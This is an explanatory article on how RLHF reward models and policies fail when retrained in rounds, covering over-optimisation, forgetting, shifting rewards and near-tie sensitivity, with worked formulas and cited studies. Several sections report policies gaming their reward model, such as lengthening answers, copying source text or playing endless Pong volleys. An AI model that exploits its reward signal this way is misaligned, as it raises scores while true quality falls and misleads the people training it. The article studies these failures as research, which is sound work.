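# Failure modes of reward models and policies that are repeatedly retrained together

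## How a reward model and a policy are retrained in turn

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains an AI model to produce outputs that people can recognise as good but cannot define with a formula, such as helpful answers or accurate summaries. The model being trained is called the policy. A second model, the reward model, scores each of the policy's outputs, and training adjusts the policy to raise those scores. The reward model learns from pairs of outputs for the same prompt, in which a person or another AI model has labelled the better one.

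A developer can go through this process once, but many collect new comparisons on the improved policy's outputs, retrain the reward model, and train the policy again. Meta gathered comparisons for its Llama 2 chat models in weekly batches, according to *Llama 2* (2023). Lambert's *Preference Data*, a chapter of a textbook on RLHF, describes weekly deliveries over about six weeks as typical of a labelling contract. Developers publish few details. Lambert writes that, as of 2026, no open model had been released with both its full human comparison data and the methods used to collect it. Much of the public evidence on repeated retraining therefore comes from a few older papers and from simulations.

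### One round, step by step

A round is one full cycle of the process, and it has four steps.

1. The current policy generates two outputs for each of a large set of prompts.
2. A person or an automated judge picks the better output of each pair.
3. The developer fits the reward model to these comparisons. The reward model is usually a language model with its final layer replaced by one that outputs a single number.
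4. The developer trains the policy by reinforcement learning: the policy generates outputs, the reward model scores them, and the training algorithm makes high-scoring outputs more likely.

The next round starts again at step 1 with the new policy.

Step 3 has to turn "this one is better" into a numerical score. Nearly all of this work uses the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952. If r(A) and r(B) are the scores of two outputs, the predicted chance that a labeller prefers A is

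P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(r(B) − r(A)))

Suppose A scores 2 and B scores 1. The formula then gives a probability of 1 / (1 + e^(−1)), or about 73%, that the labeller prefers A. Equal scores give 50%, and a lead of 3 points gives about 95%. Fitting the reward model adjusts its scores to make the actual labels as probable as possible, by minimising −log P for the observed choice. This loss is 0.31 if the labeller chooses A and 1.31 if the labeller chooses B. A label for B pushes the two scores closer together or reverses them. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) compares the formula to the Elo ratings of chess players, where the gap between two ratings predicts who will win.

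This formula uses only the differences between scores. Adding 10 to every score leaves the predictions unchanged, so the comparisons alone don't determine what a score of zero means. Researchers who retrain a reward model therefore often rescale its scores. Otherwise the same output's score could jump from 1 to 11 between rounds even if the labellers' opinion of it stayed the same.

Step 4 usually adds a restraint. The developer keeps a fixed copy of the starting model, the reference policy, and charges the policy for moving away from it. The quantity to maximise is

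average of r(x, y) − β × KL(policy ‖ reference policy)

where x is a prompt, y is an output, and β sets the strength of the charge. KL stands for Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution has moved from another. For a single output the KL penalty comes to β × log(p / p_ref), where p is the probability that the policy gives to the output and p_ref is the probability under the reference policy.

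If an output A scores 2.0 and the policy produces it 20 times as often as the reference policy would, the logarithm of that ratio is about 3. With β = 0.1, the penalty is therefore 0.3 and the net reward is 1.7. A plainer output B scores 1.8 and has no penalty, because the policy produces it exactly as often as the reference policy does. Training will therefore shift probability from A to B until A's probability relative to B's is e^(0.2/0.1), or about 7.4, times what it was under the reference policy. With β = 0.001, the penalty on A would be only 0.003, and training would keep shifting probability towards A.

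Both penalty strengths have been used in published work. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) used 0.1 for summaries of news articles in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, an early application of the method to text at OpenAI. They wanted to keep the policy within the range where the reward model's scores were meaningful. Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) used 0.001 at Anthropic in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, and thought a penalty that small might be unnecessary. Their policies typically stayed within a divergence of 100, so the penalty subtracted at most 0.1 points from the reward. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, a 0.1-point lead raises the probability that a response is preferred from 50% to 52.5%.

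### Over-optimisation

The reward model approximates human judgement, and the policy is trained to maximise the reward model's score. Over-optimisation means raising that score while true quality stalls or falls. Some papers define it more narrowly. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026), for example, uses the term only when true reward falls as the score rises.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured the effect in a simulation. Human labels are too expensive for this kind of measurement, so a large fixed reward model of 6 billion parameters, the gold reward model, took the place of the labellers. It labelled 100,000 pairs of outputs. The researchers trained smaller reward models on most of those labels, trained policies against the smaller models, and tracked what the gold reward model made of the results. The smaller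 model's score kept climbing. The gold score rose at first and then fell. With d as the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, the gold score followed

R(d) = d × (a − b log d)

where a and b are constants that the researchers fitted to the data. The curve peaks where log d = a/b − 1, and training beyond that point makes the outputs worse. Larger reward models had a smaller b, and so a later peak. The KL penalty did not raise the gold score attainable at a given distance in these experiments. It acted like stopping the training early, though Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend heavily on their training settings.

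The fall occurs because the reward model learns rules that hold only for answers like those in its training data. Suppose that longer answers are better in every comparison it was trained on. It will score length highly, and the policy will write longer and longer answers, well past the point where length helps. The training data contain no answers that long, so nothing in them contradicts the rule that longer is better. OpenAI's researchers had seen policies lengthen their answers in this way.

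### Why the reward model does not stay frozen

The length example also shows why developers do not train one good reward model and keep using it. A reward model is most reliable on outputs like those in its training comparisons, which came from an earlier policy. Successful training moves the policy away from those outputs, so the reward model becomes less reliable.

The best-known demonstration dates from 2017 and involves the video game Pong, in which each player moves a paddle to return a ball and scores when the opponent misses. Christiano and colleagues normally collected comparisons between clips of play throughout training. To test whether this mattered, they ran a variant with the same number of comparisons, all collected at the start. In Pong, the variant sometimes produced an agent that had learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, and it played extremely long volleys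 that repeated the same sequence. The comparisons were based on the game's true score, so human error cannot be the cause. Christiano and colleagues attribute the failure to the way the situations an agent meets change as it learns, so that a reward model fitted only to early play captures only part of the true reward. An untrained player presumably loses many more points than it wins, so few early clips would contain much information about scoring.

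This evidence is limited because the published curves average only three runs and the paper describes the failure as happening "sometimes". It does show that accurate labels don't prevent the failure if they all describe an early policy.

Bai and colleagues found a related weakness in language models five years later. They checked whether reward models were calibrated, so that outputs given a 73% chance of winning, for example, won about 73% of the time. Calibration was good within the ordinary range of scores, and very good for reward models trained only on helpfulness, but both calibration and robustness got worse at high scores. In one test they split their comparisons in half, trained a reward model on each half, and trained a policy against only one of the reward models. The two reward models gave the policy similar scores for roughly the first 150,000 training samples. After that, the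 one used to train the policy gave higher scores than the other. The test probably understates the problem, since two reward models trained on similar data can make the same mistakes.

Bai and colleagues attribute the weakness to a lack of comparisons between high-scoring outputs, which are the outputs the policy learns to produce. In *The Flip Side of RLHF*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) describe the same problem in current systems, whose reward models become miscalibrated on the kinds of output that optimisation produces most often. The problem also affects AI agents that search for information over many steps. *CAFE* (2026) notes that each update to such an agent changes the mistakes it makes, so feedback learned from older attempts may no longer be relevant.

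Gao and colleagues predict that a policy gains an extra gold score of b × d × log k if it covers the same total distance d in k equal rounds, with a new reward model for each. Going from one round to two adds about 0.69 × b × d, and going from two to four adds the same amount again. They assume that a and b stay constant from round to round and that distances add up, but they did not test either assumption. Because the number of rounds does not change a in their derivation, repeated rounds should not reduce the part of the error that comes from plain noise in the reward model.

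### Anthropic's recipe for repeated rounds

Bai and colleagues used their calibration results to argue for a procedure they call iterated online RLHF. They train the best policy they can and have crowdworkers compare its outputs. They mix the new comparisons with all the existing ones, train new reward models on the mixture, train new policies against those, and repeat the process. A policy trained for high scores should generate outputs at the top of the reward model's score range, where more data would help the reward model most.

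The researchers retrained the reward model and policy roughly weekly for about five weeks, collecting 22,000 helpfulness comparisons from the successive policies. They worried that reinforcement learning would make the policy's outputs, and therefore the new data, less varied. They partly addressed this by giving crowdworkers several versions of the policy at once, including some from earlier rounds.

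Crowdworkers preferred the resulting policy to its predecessors, but it also had more data and better training settings. A controlled experiment therefore compared two policies that differed only in their comparison data. One used about 44,000 comparisons from the initial model alone. The other used about 15,000 from each of three sources: the initial model, a version that generated several outputs and kept the one with the highest score, and the policies from the repeated rounds. Crowdworkers clearly preferred the policy with the mixed data. This is good evidence that the source of the comparisons matters as well as their number. It doesn't show how much of the gain came from the repeated rounds, because the mixed data added two new sources and only one of them came from those rounds. The original problem also remained, as crowdworkers' ratings of the later policies still failed to match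 the reward models' predictions.

### Continuous updating or separate rounds

In each of Anthropic's rounds, the reward model stayed fixed while the policy trained. The 2017 system instead ran three processes at the same time: the agent played, people compared clips of its play, and the reward model trained on all the comparisons so far. Labels arrived quickly at first to give the reward model a sound start, then continued more slowly so that it could still adapt.

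Ziegler and colleagues tried something close to this with text. They retrained the reward model 19 times during a single policy run, pausing the policy whenever labelling fell behind. Labellers preferred the resulting policy to one trained with a frozen reward model in 64% of cases for summaries of Reddit posts (the paper's introduction gives 71%) and 65% for summaries of news articles. On two simpler tasks, continuing a text in a cheerful or a vividly descriptive style, a frozen reward model worked just as well. Updating seems to have mattered more where the task was harder and needed more labels, although Ziegler and colleagues caution that their training runs varied a good deal.

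They nevertheless recommended against continuous updating, because a bug in any part stopped the whole system and it was hard to study one part at a time. The worst problem was quality control. By the time the labelling company had identified a careless worker, some of that worker's labels had already been used to train the reward model. The researchers also failed to notice in time that the labellers were rewarding copying, and the final policy copied whole sentences from the source 71% of the time for Reddit posts and 98% of the time for news articles. As a compromise, the researchers proposed retraining in separate rounds, with time to inspect each batch of labels.

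*Efficient Exploration at Scale* (Asghari, Chute and colleagues, Google DeepMind, 2026) compared a frozen reward model with one retrained in separate rounds of 25,600 comparisons and one updated continuously, after every 64 comparisons. Both forms of updating did much better than the frozen reward model. Shorter rounds helped more, but they took more compute because each round required training two models from scratch. Continuous updating avoided this retraining, but with earlier algorithms, performance collapsed after some number of batches. Adding a small positive constant to the training signal for every output prevented the collapse. With a further method for choosing the most informative pairs, the continuous system needed fewer than 20,000 comparisons to match the frozen system's result at 200,000.

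A reward model built on Gemini 1.5 Pro supplied all of these labels. Its judgments do not vary through carelessness or shifting standards, so the experiment does not test the 2019 complaint about quality control.

### A fresh checkpoint or the last one

Timing is one decision, and the starting point of each retraining is another. A developer can start the reward model afresh from the same original checkpoint every time, or continue from the weights of the previous round. The same choice arises for the policy. The systems differ more than the common name RLHF suggests:

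| Work | Reward model starts from | Data for the reward model | Policy starts from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Christiano and colleagues | Last weights | All comparisons so far | Last weights |
| Ziegler and colleagues | Original language model | All comparisons so far | Last weights |
| Bai and colleagues | Fresh model | Old and new comparisons mixed | Fresh model |
| Asghari and colleagues, separate rounds | Initial weights | All comparisons so far | Initial weights |
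| Asghari and colleagues, continuous | Last weights | Newest batch | Last weights |
| Wang and colleagues | Last weights | Newest outputs, graded by the reward model itself | Last weights |
| *CAFE* | Last weights, shared with the policy | Newest outputs | Last weights, shared with the feedback model |

Training the reward model from scratch discards the errors in its old weights, but it makes sense only if the developer keeps the old comparisons and trains on all of them again. Ziegler and colleagues could do this because human labels are expensive, so there are never very many. Continuing from the old weights takes less compute and keeps what the model has already learned, including its mistakes. Many combinations are possible, and *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) compared several of them over four simulated rounds.

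### The outdated reward model and the five failures of retraining

An outdated reward model makes errors because it was trained on comparisons of an earlier policy's outputs. The Pong agent's endless volleys are an error of this kind, and the direct remedy is to collect new comparisons of current outputs. This failure also occurs when a developer never retrains the reward model. Five other failures are caused by the retraining itself or get worse over successive rounds, and fresh data alone may not prevent them.

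Forgetting occurs when a retrained model does worse on outputs or tasks that an earlier version handled well. Nonstationarity is a change over time in the reward or data that a learner faces. Here, each update of the reward model changes the objective that the policy is trained on. Oscillation occurs when successive rounds overcorrect in opposite directions, for example by making answers too long and then too short. A self-reinforcing error is a reward model error that the policy exploits and that retraining preserves or enlarges. *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF* (2026) attributes this loop to the influence of the policy's outputs on the next reward model. Label noise, or random error in the labels, becomes more common when the policy improves and the quality gap, the true difference between the two outputs in a comparison, narrows.

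## Forgetting how to judge earlier outputs

Developers retrain a reward model so that it can judge the policy's latest outputs, but the same training can make it worse at judging older ones. It then misranks pairs of outputs that it used to rank correctly. This differs from forgetting in the policy, which makes the policy worse at a task such as writing verse. Either model can forget without the other. For example, the policy may still follow a rule that the reward model no longer applies.

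An outdated reward model has the opposite weakness. It still judges old outputs well but fails on new ones. *HPSv3++* (2026), a paper on reward models for image generators, reports figures for both problems. Before retraining, the reward model agreed with people on 77.6% of comparisons in an older test set, but on only about 67% of comparisons between images from a newer generator. Training on comparisons of the newer images raised accuracy on them to 75% for aesthetic quality and 80% for how well an image matched its prompt, but accuracy on the older test set fell to 76.5%.

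The ten-point gap before retraining only roughly measures how outdated the model was, since people answered different questions for the two test sets. The later one-point fall is forgetting, measured on a single test set. It might have been larger if the researchers had not removed the part of any update that conflicted with a batch of older comparisons. They did not report a version trained without this safeguard.

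### Overwritten knowledge and missing cases

How a reward model forgets depends on where its retraining starts. If it continues from its last weights, training on new comparisons can alter the weights that encoded the old knowledge. Researchers call severe cases catastrophic forgetting. If the developer instead starts from a fresh checkpoint and trains only on the latest comparisons, the new reward model never learns the old rules, because the cases that taught them are missing from its data.

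The two mechanisms need different remedies. A developer can limit overwriting by making smaller updates to the weights, or by penalising changes to the weights that mattered most for earlier comparisons. Neither helps a model that starts afresh, because its weights hold no old knowledge to protect. It must be trained on the old comparisons, or on new ones that teach the same rules. Pooling all the comparisons collected so far supplies the old ones in both situations.

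Overwriting may also be easier to reverse. *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models* (2026) studied language models fine-tuned on narrower data than before. The models' outputs changed quickly, but the internal representations behind the lost behaviour faded slowly, which would explain why other researchers have recovered seemingly lost abilities with different prompts. The experiments did not include reward models. If reward models behave the same way, a few old comparisons might restore a recently overwritten rule, while a model started afresh would have to relearn it fully.

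### How a penalty for rudeness can fade

Suppose the policy is sometimes rude in the first round, and labellers prefer its polite answers. The reward model learns to subtract 3 points for rudeness. If a polite answer scores 2, a rude version scores −1, and the Bradley-Terry formula gives a 95% chance that a labeller prefers the polite one. The policy trains against this reward model and stops being rude.

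By the third round, every comparison is between two polite outputs, so a penalty for rudeness affects neither score. The reward model therefore fits that round's labels equally well whether it penalizes rudeness by 3 points, ignores it, or rewards it.

Suppose the developer trains only on the latest comparisons. A reward model started from a fresh checkpoint has no data to learn the rudeness penalty from. One that continues from its last weights starts with the penalty but can lose it, because a neural network uses the same weights for many judgements. An update that teaches the model to prefer shorter answers, for example, may also shift its score for rudeness, and no comparison in the data would correct the shift. If the penalty shrinks from 3 points to 0.2, the predicted preference for the polite answer falls from 95% to 55%.

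The KL penalty offers little protection here, because the reference policy was sometimes rude. If it was rude 5% of the time, the reward model no longer penalizes rudeness, and training reaches its optimum, the policy will again be rude 5% of the time. If the reward model also gives rude answers an extra 0.2 points, perhaps because they are blunt and short, then with β = 0.1 the odds of rudeness will be e^(0.2/0.1), or about 7.4, times those of the reference policy, and the policy will be rude about 28% of the time.

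A policy that continues from its last weights might stay polite for longer, because training can reinforce rude outputs only if the policy produces them. In either case, the developer could easily miss the problem, since the reward model may be highly accurate on all of the third round's comparisons.

A similar problem affects generative adversarial networks, an older type of image model. One network, the generator, makes images while another, the discriminator, learns to tell them from real ones. *Self-Supervised GAN to Counter Forgetting* (2018) warns that a generator can go back to its old images once the discriminator has forgotten them. *Generative Adversarial Network Training is a Continual Learning Problem* (2018) measured this forgetting on images of handwritten digits. After fine-tuning on a generator's newer fakes, the discriminator became much worse at recognising the earlier ones.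 Penalising changes to important weights reduced the drop but did not prevent it.

### Direct measurements in reward models

Few researchers have measured forgetting in reward models directly. The clearest figures come from *CPPO*, by Zhang, Lei and colleagues (2024), who split human comparisons of Reddit summaries into those for posts about relationships and those for posts about 28 other subjects. They trained a reward model on the relationship posts, where it agreed with people on 74.4% of test comparisons, and then continued training it only on the other subjects. Its accuracy on relationship posts fell to 69.7%. Since guessing would score 50%, the model lost about a fifth of its advantage over chance. When the researchers penalized changes to the weights that mattered most for the relationship posts, accuracy on those posts fell only to 72.0%, and the model learned the new subjects almost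 as well as it did without the penalty.

The policy also got worse at summarizing relationship posts, and part of this decline seems to have come from the reward model's forgetting. Zhang and colleagues trained policies on the same two parts in turn and scored their summaries of these posts with a larger reward model trained on all the comparisons. After the second part, the score fell by 0.144 from about 2.63. It fell by only 0.080 when they protected the reward model from forgetting but left the policy's training unchanged, and by 0.061 when they retrained both models on the combined data. The experiment does not reproduce the usual loop, however, because the data changed in subject and did not come from successive versions of a policy.

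Small sets of new comparisons may be especially risky. *FLoRA* (2025) describes a simulated robot that had learned to close a drawer. The researchers fine-tuned its reward model on a small number of new preferences about movement style. The reward model then gave high scores only in a narrow range of situations, and a policy trained on it learned to avoid the left side of the drawer. The researchers call this catastrophic reward forgetting, although their evidence of damage to the reward model is a map of its scores, not a test on older comparisons.

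In *Mutual-Taught for Co-adapting Policy and Reward Models*, Shi, Huang and colleagues (2025) started each new reward model from the same base reward model, which could already rank general chat responses. Training it only on comparisons between the newest policy's outputs and the previous policy's made it slightly worse on a standard test. Adding comparisons labelled by the original reward model avoided the decline. Shi and colleagues suggest that the added data prevented forgetting, but label quality could also explain the result, because the new comparisons had no human labels. Apart from some pairs that they filtered out, they assumed that the newer policy's output was better.

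Retraining does not always cause forgetting. In *Cooper*, Hong, Yan and colleagues (2025) updated a reward model throughout the training of a policy that solved mathematics problems. The reward model's accuracy on a fixed test set stayed at about 89.7%, varying by less than half a point. When they instead kept the reward model frozen, the policy learned to exploit it and ended up less accurate than before training. For each update, they paired an answer that a rule-based checker had confirmed as correct with an incorrect rewrite of it. Every new comparison therefore exercised the same skill, checking a solution against a reference answer, whereas in the rudeness example the new comparisons no longer involve the old rule.

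None of these experiments tested a series of reward models on human comparisons from each earlier round of the same policy's training. Meta could have run this test with its *Llama 2* data, since it held out 1,000 comparisons from every batch as a test set, but its main accuracy figures combine the batches.

### Preferences learned one after another

More evidence comes from direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a policy on comparisons without a separate reward model. The policy in effect contains its own reward model, which scores an output as β × log(p / p_ref), the same quantity that the KL penalty subtracts from the reward for a single output. Researchers can therefore check how well the policy ranks the outputs in old comparisons, as they would with a reward model.

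Bhandari, Fay and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Uniform Forgetting*, trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on one objective and then another, in both orders, using four public datasets. Accuracy here is the share of test comparisons in which training has shifted the policy towards the preferred output, relative to the original model. A score of 50% means no overall shift.

| Dataset | Trained first on | Then on | Accuracy on the first objective, before and after the second |
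|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | Helpfulness | Harmlessness | 66.1% → 55.4% |
| HH-RLHF | Harmlessness | Helpfulness | 67.0% → 61.4% |
| HelpSteer2 | Coherence | Verbosity | 66.0% → 57.0% |
| HelpSteer2 | Verbosity | Coherence | 86.1% → 80.1% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | Helpfulness | Harmlessness | 67.3% → 57.4% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | Harmlessness | Helpfulness | 95.6% → 95.9% |
| UltraFeedback | Following instructions | Honesty | 85.1% → 87.8% |
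| UltraFeedback | Honesty | Following instructions | 82.4% → 84.1% |

Accuracy fell by 6 to 11 points in five of the eight cases but stayed above 50%. It rose in both UltraFeedback cases, where the two objectives overlap. Training on instruction-following alone had already raised accuracy on honesty to 84.3%. An old preference seems to survive if the new comparisons still reinforce it. The harmlessness preference in PKU-SafeRLHF also survived, and it was already very strong after the first stage of training.

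When a policy was trained on the helpfulness data in HH-RLHF and then on the harmlessness data, it lost the most on the comparisons it had previously ranked most confidently.

Bhandari and colleagues also found that the two objectives pushed the weights in almost perpendicular directions in every case, rather than opposite ones. They therefore think direct conflict is an unlikely cause, and list the loss of exposure to old data among the possible explanations. They call this evidence suggestive because they measured only the added weights that they trained, about 1% of the model.

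### Llama 2's lost rhymes

The best-known report of forgetting in RLHF, from 2023, concerns a policy, Meta's *Llama 2* chat model. Meta trained five successive versions, using rejection sampling for the early ones: the current model wrote several answers to each prompt, the reward model picked the best, and Meta fine-tuned the model on the chosen answers. The third version learned only from answers written by the second, and it was better overall but worse at writing rhyming poems. For later versions, Meta added the best answers from all earlier ones and reported that this fixed the problem and considerably improved performance.

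The case does not show that a reward model forgot anything, because the restriction to recent data applied to the answers the policy learned from, and Meta trained its final helpfulness reward model on all of its helpfulness comparisons. The evidence is also informal, since Meta's researchers noticed the decline by reading outputs and published no figures for it or for the recovery. The reward model and the prompts also changed as new batches arrived, so the added answers may not explain all of the improvement.

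A theoretical result supports Meta's remedy, however. Balasubramanian and Kasiviswanathan (2026), in *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training*, consider a model that produces an old behaviour in a share w of its outputs and a new behaviour in the rest. If the two behaviours never overlap and the developer fine-tunes the model only on examples of the new one, the training loss includes the term

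log(1 / (1 − w))

This term is 0.69 when w is 50%, 0.11 when w is 10%, and zero only when w is zero. Training therefore eliminates the old behaviour, even if the model could still perform it perfectly. If a fraction of the training examples show the old behaviour, the best value of w is that fraction. Meta's case was less extreme, since the second version presumably still wrote some rhyming verse.

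### When reinforcement learning forgets

Rejection sampling trains a policy on a fixed set of chosen answers. In reinforcement learning, the policy generates new outputs as it changes, and this seems to reduce forgetting. In *Retaining by Doing*, Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025) trained models of 1 to 8 billion parameters on one task, such as arithmetic or following instructions, and tested them on others. Reinforcement learning improved the target task without noticeable losses elsewhere. Fine-tuning on correct answers from the starting model, which is close to Meta's recipe, caused much larger losses for a similar gain. Chen and colleagues attributed the difference mainly to the fresh outputs, not the KL penalty. Generating new answers at the start of each pass through the data substantially reduced forgetting even in fine-tuning.

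*RL's Razor* (2025) reached a similar conclusion about reinforcement learning. It found that the KL divergence between the trained policy and its starting point, measured on the new task, predicted how much the policy forgot.

This protection has limits. In *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization*, Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained models on a series of varied tasks combining images and text, and standard reinforcement learning still caused catastrophic forgetting. They point out that the usual KL penalty covers only prompts from the current task, while forgetting is a change in how the model responds to prompts from earlier tasks. Similarly, if a round of RLHF included no requests for poems, the KL penalty would not directly penalise changes in how the policy writes them.

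In *Taming the Implicit* (2026), two common reinforcement learning algorithms caused little forgetting in most early stages of a training sequence but pronounced forgetting in later ones, especially after a stage on mathematics and logic. *Simple Recipe Works* (2026) found little forgetting in large robot-control models trained on one task after another. This result depended on several conditions, including a large pretrained model, and removing any one of them caused catastrophic forgetting.

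The favourable results of 2025 came from tasks with a fixed test of success, so retraining could not change the reward. RLHF has no such fixed test. In the analysis by Balasubramanian and Kasiviswanathan, reinforcement learning preserves an old behaviour because the target it trains towards still includes that behaviour. In RLHF, the reward model helps to define the target. If retraining has erased the reward model's penalty for rudeness, the target includes rude answers again, and even a training method that causes little forgetting will move the policy towards them.

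## Learning from a reward that keeps changing

Retraining a reward model can disrupt the policy even if the reward model forgets nothing, because the scores the policy learns from change. Reinforcement learning is simplest when the same output always earns the same reward.

Repeatedly retraining the two models together changes both the reward model's training data and the reward used to train the policy. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes retraining the reward model after every policy update as desirable but computationally infeasible. Developers usually retrain it at intervals instead, so the reward stays fixed for a while and then changes abruptly. The change can raise or lower all the scores, widen or narrow the gaps between them, or reverse the order of two outputs that score almost the same.

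### When all the scores rise together

Comparisons fix only the differences between the scores of answers to the same prompt, so retraining could add 1 point to the score of every answer to one prompt and 3 points to the score of every answer to another without fitting the labels any worse. *Poolwise* (2026) shows that such shifts do not change the reward model's training loss, its accuracy on comparisons or its ranking of the answers to each prompt. A developer who checks only those measures will not notice the shift. Training on numerical ratings of single answers would fix the scores themselves.

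A shift does not change which policy is best, because every possible output for a prompt gains the same amount. It can still disrupt the training algorithm. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard algorithm for RLHF, uses an extra model to predict the score that the policy will get, and subtracts this prediction, the value estimate, from the actual score to get the advantage. Training makes outputs with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely.

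Suppose the policy gives answers A and B equally often, and retraining raises both scores by 1:

| | Score of A | Score of B | Value estimate | Advantage of A | Advantage of B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before retraining | 2 | 1 | 1.5 | +0.5 | −0.5 |
| Just after retraining | 3 | 2 | 1.5 | +1.5 | +0.5 |
| After the value estimate catches up | 3 | 2 | 2.5 | +0.5 | −0.5 |

Just after retraining, both answers look better than expected, so training reinforces B even though it is the worse one. In the simplest algorithms, this error cancels out over many samples because the extra point pushes equally hard towards A and B, but it makes each batch noisier. Before retraining, samples of either answer moved the policy towards A. Afterwards, each sample of B moves the policy towards B, and a batch that is more than three-quarters B moves it the wrong way overall.

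If the scores fall by 1 instead, both advantages are negative. Training then makes both answers less likely and shifts probability towards outputs the policy did not sample, which may be worse.

*Pairwise Proximal Policy Optimization* (2023) proves that PPO can make different updates under two reward models that differ only by a constant for each prompt, even when it starts from the same value estimates. Errors in these estimates can also affect a whole output at once. RLHF usually gives one score to the complete output, and *S2T-RLHF* (2026) notes that when the value estimate is imperfect, the advantages of all the output's tokens (the word fragments a model generates one at a time) often have the same sign.

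Neither result shows how much damage a typical retraining does. A uniform rise of 1 point should be easy to correct, since the value estimate needs the same adjustment everywhere. Shifts that differ between prompts should take longer to correct. The problem also depends on carrying old value estimates forward, so a developer who trains a new value model for each round avoids most of it.

### Comparing outputs for the same prompt

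Some algorithms need no value estimate at all. In group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), the policy writes several outputs for one prompt, and the algorithm compares their scores with each other:

advantage = (score − group mean) / group standard deviation

If three outputs for the same prompt score 1, 2 and 3, their advantages are about −1.2, 0 and +1.2. If retraining adds 1 to every score, the group mean also rises by 1 and the advantages stay the same. The shift can differ between prompts without changing the advantages, because each group contains outputs for only one prompt. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2026) reports that algorithms that compute advantages this way have become the mainstream choice because they are efficient. Stale value estimates are therefore a smaller problem for language models than when PPO dominated.

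Dividing by the standard deviation also cancels changes of scale. Scores of 2, 4 and 6 give the same advantages as 1, 2 and 3, but so do 2.00, 2.01 and 2.02, where the differences may be meaningless. *StaRPO* (2026) points out that comparisons within a group are informative only when the rewards differ enough.

*Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* warns that a single wrong score can also distort the whole group. Suppose three outputs score 1, 2 and 3, and a newly retrained reward model mistakenly gives a fourth output 10. The mean rises to 4, so the output that scored 3 now has a negative advantage of about −0.3, and training discourages what may be the best answer in the group.

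### Wider gaps and near ties

Unlike a shift, a change in the gaps between scores does alter which policy is best. If the reference policy gives two answers equally often, the KL penalty has coefficient β, and training reaches its optimum, the share of the higher-scoring answer is

1 / (1 + e^(−gap/β))

This is the Bradley-Terry formula with the score gap divided by β. At β = 1, the policy would give each answer as often as labellers are predicted to prefer it. Smaller coefficients magnify the preference:

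| Score gap | Predicted share of labellers who prefer the answer | Policy's share at β = 0.1 | Policy's share at β = 0.005 |
|---|---|---|---|
| +0.2 | 55.0% | 88% | over 99.9% |
| +0.1 | 52.5% | 73% | over 99.9% |
| +0.02 | 50.5% | 55% | 98% |
| −0.02 | 49.5% | 45% | 2% |

With a coefficient β of 0.1, doubling the reward gap between two answers from 0.1 to 0.2 raises the better answer's share from 73% to 88%. Halving β to 0.05 would have the same effect. A developer who keeps β fixed between rounds may therefore still loosen or tighten the restraint on the policy if retraining changes the reward gaps.

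The comparisons contain information about the size of reward gaps, because wider gaps predict more one-sided labels. But the gaps a reward model learns also depend on how long it trains and how consistent the labels are. Two reward models can rank every pair the same way and still lead to noticeably different policies.

Near ties are more fragile. With an illustrative coefficient of 0.005, which lies between the published values of 0.1 and 0.001, moving the gap from +0.02 to −0.02 cuts an answer's share from 98% to 2%. The predicted preference of labellers changes by only one percentage point. Ordinary noise in a new batch of labels could easily cause a change that small, and repeated reversals could make the policy oscillate between rounds.

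The policy may be slow to follow such a reversal. With β = 0.001 and a reward gap of 0.02, the optimal policy produces the lower-scoring answer about 2 times in a billion. If the retrained reward model then scores that answer higher, the policy will still almost never produce it, so training will have almost no examples of it to reinforce.

Developers can look for outputs that a retrained reward model might start to discourage after previously encouraging them. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) calculates the smallest change to the reward model's weights that would flip the sign of an output's advantage. If that change is tiny, slight retraining could be enough to cause the reversal.

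### When a small change in reward moves the best policy

*The Policy Cliff* (Xu, 2025) analyzes this sensitivity more generally, studying how the best policy changes as the reward changes. Xu assumes that the sets of possible situations and actions are compact (roughly, closed and bounded) and that rewards and transitions vary continuously. A language model with a finite vocabulary and a maximum output length automatically meets these conditions. Xu also assumes that each step into the future multiplies a reward's weight by a factor γ that is less than 1.

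Under these assumptions, the value of each action changes smoothly with the reward. If no reward changes by more than δ, the value of an action under the best policy changes by at most δ / (1 − γ). The best policy also changes smoothly when one action is strictly best and remains so for similar rewards, but it can change abruptly when two actions tie exactly, because an arbitrarily small bonus for one of them makes it the only best choice.

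A policy that splits its choices evenly between m tied actions then has to move (m − 1)/m of its probability to the winner. That is half the probability for two tied actions and 90% for ten. Ties are common in language, where many wordings can be equally good, and in tasks that reward only a correct final answer.

An entropy bonus removes these sudden jumps. It is an extra reward for spreading probability over several actions, and its coefficient, α, sets its strength. Xu proves that the share of probability that moves is then at most

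δ / (2α(1 − γ))

This limit applies to the two-answer example because a KL penalty works like an entropy bonus when the reference policy gives both answers equally often. There is only one choice to make, so γ can be zero. The gap moves from +0.02 to −0.02 when one score falls by 0.02 and the other rises by 0.02, so δ is 0.02. With a KL coefficient of 0.1, the limit is 10 percentage points, almost exactly the actual change from 55% to 45%. With a coefficient of 0.005, the formula gives 200 points, which is uninformative because a probability can't change by more than 100. The actual change is 96 points.

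The assumption about γ is also a problem for language models. *S2T-RLHF* notes that RLHF typically sets γ at or near 1. If each token counts as a separate action, a γ of 0.99 makes Xu's limit 100 times looser, and a γ of 1 removes it. Treating the whole output as a single action, as in the example, avoids this problem. The analysis also describes the best possible policy, but real training moves toward it gradually and may stop well before reaching it.

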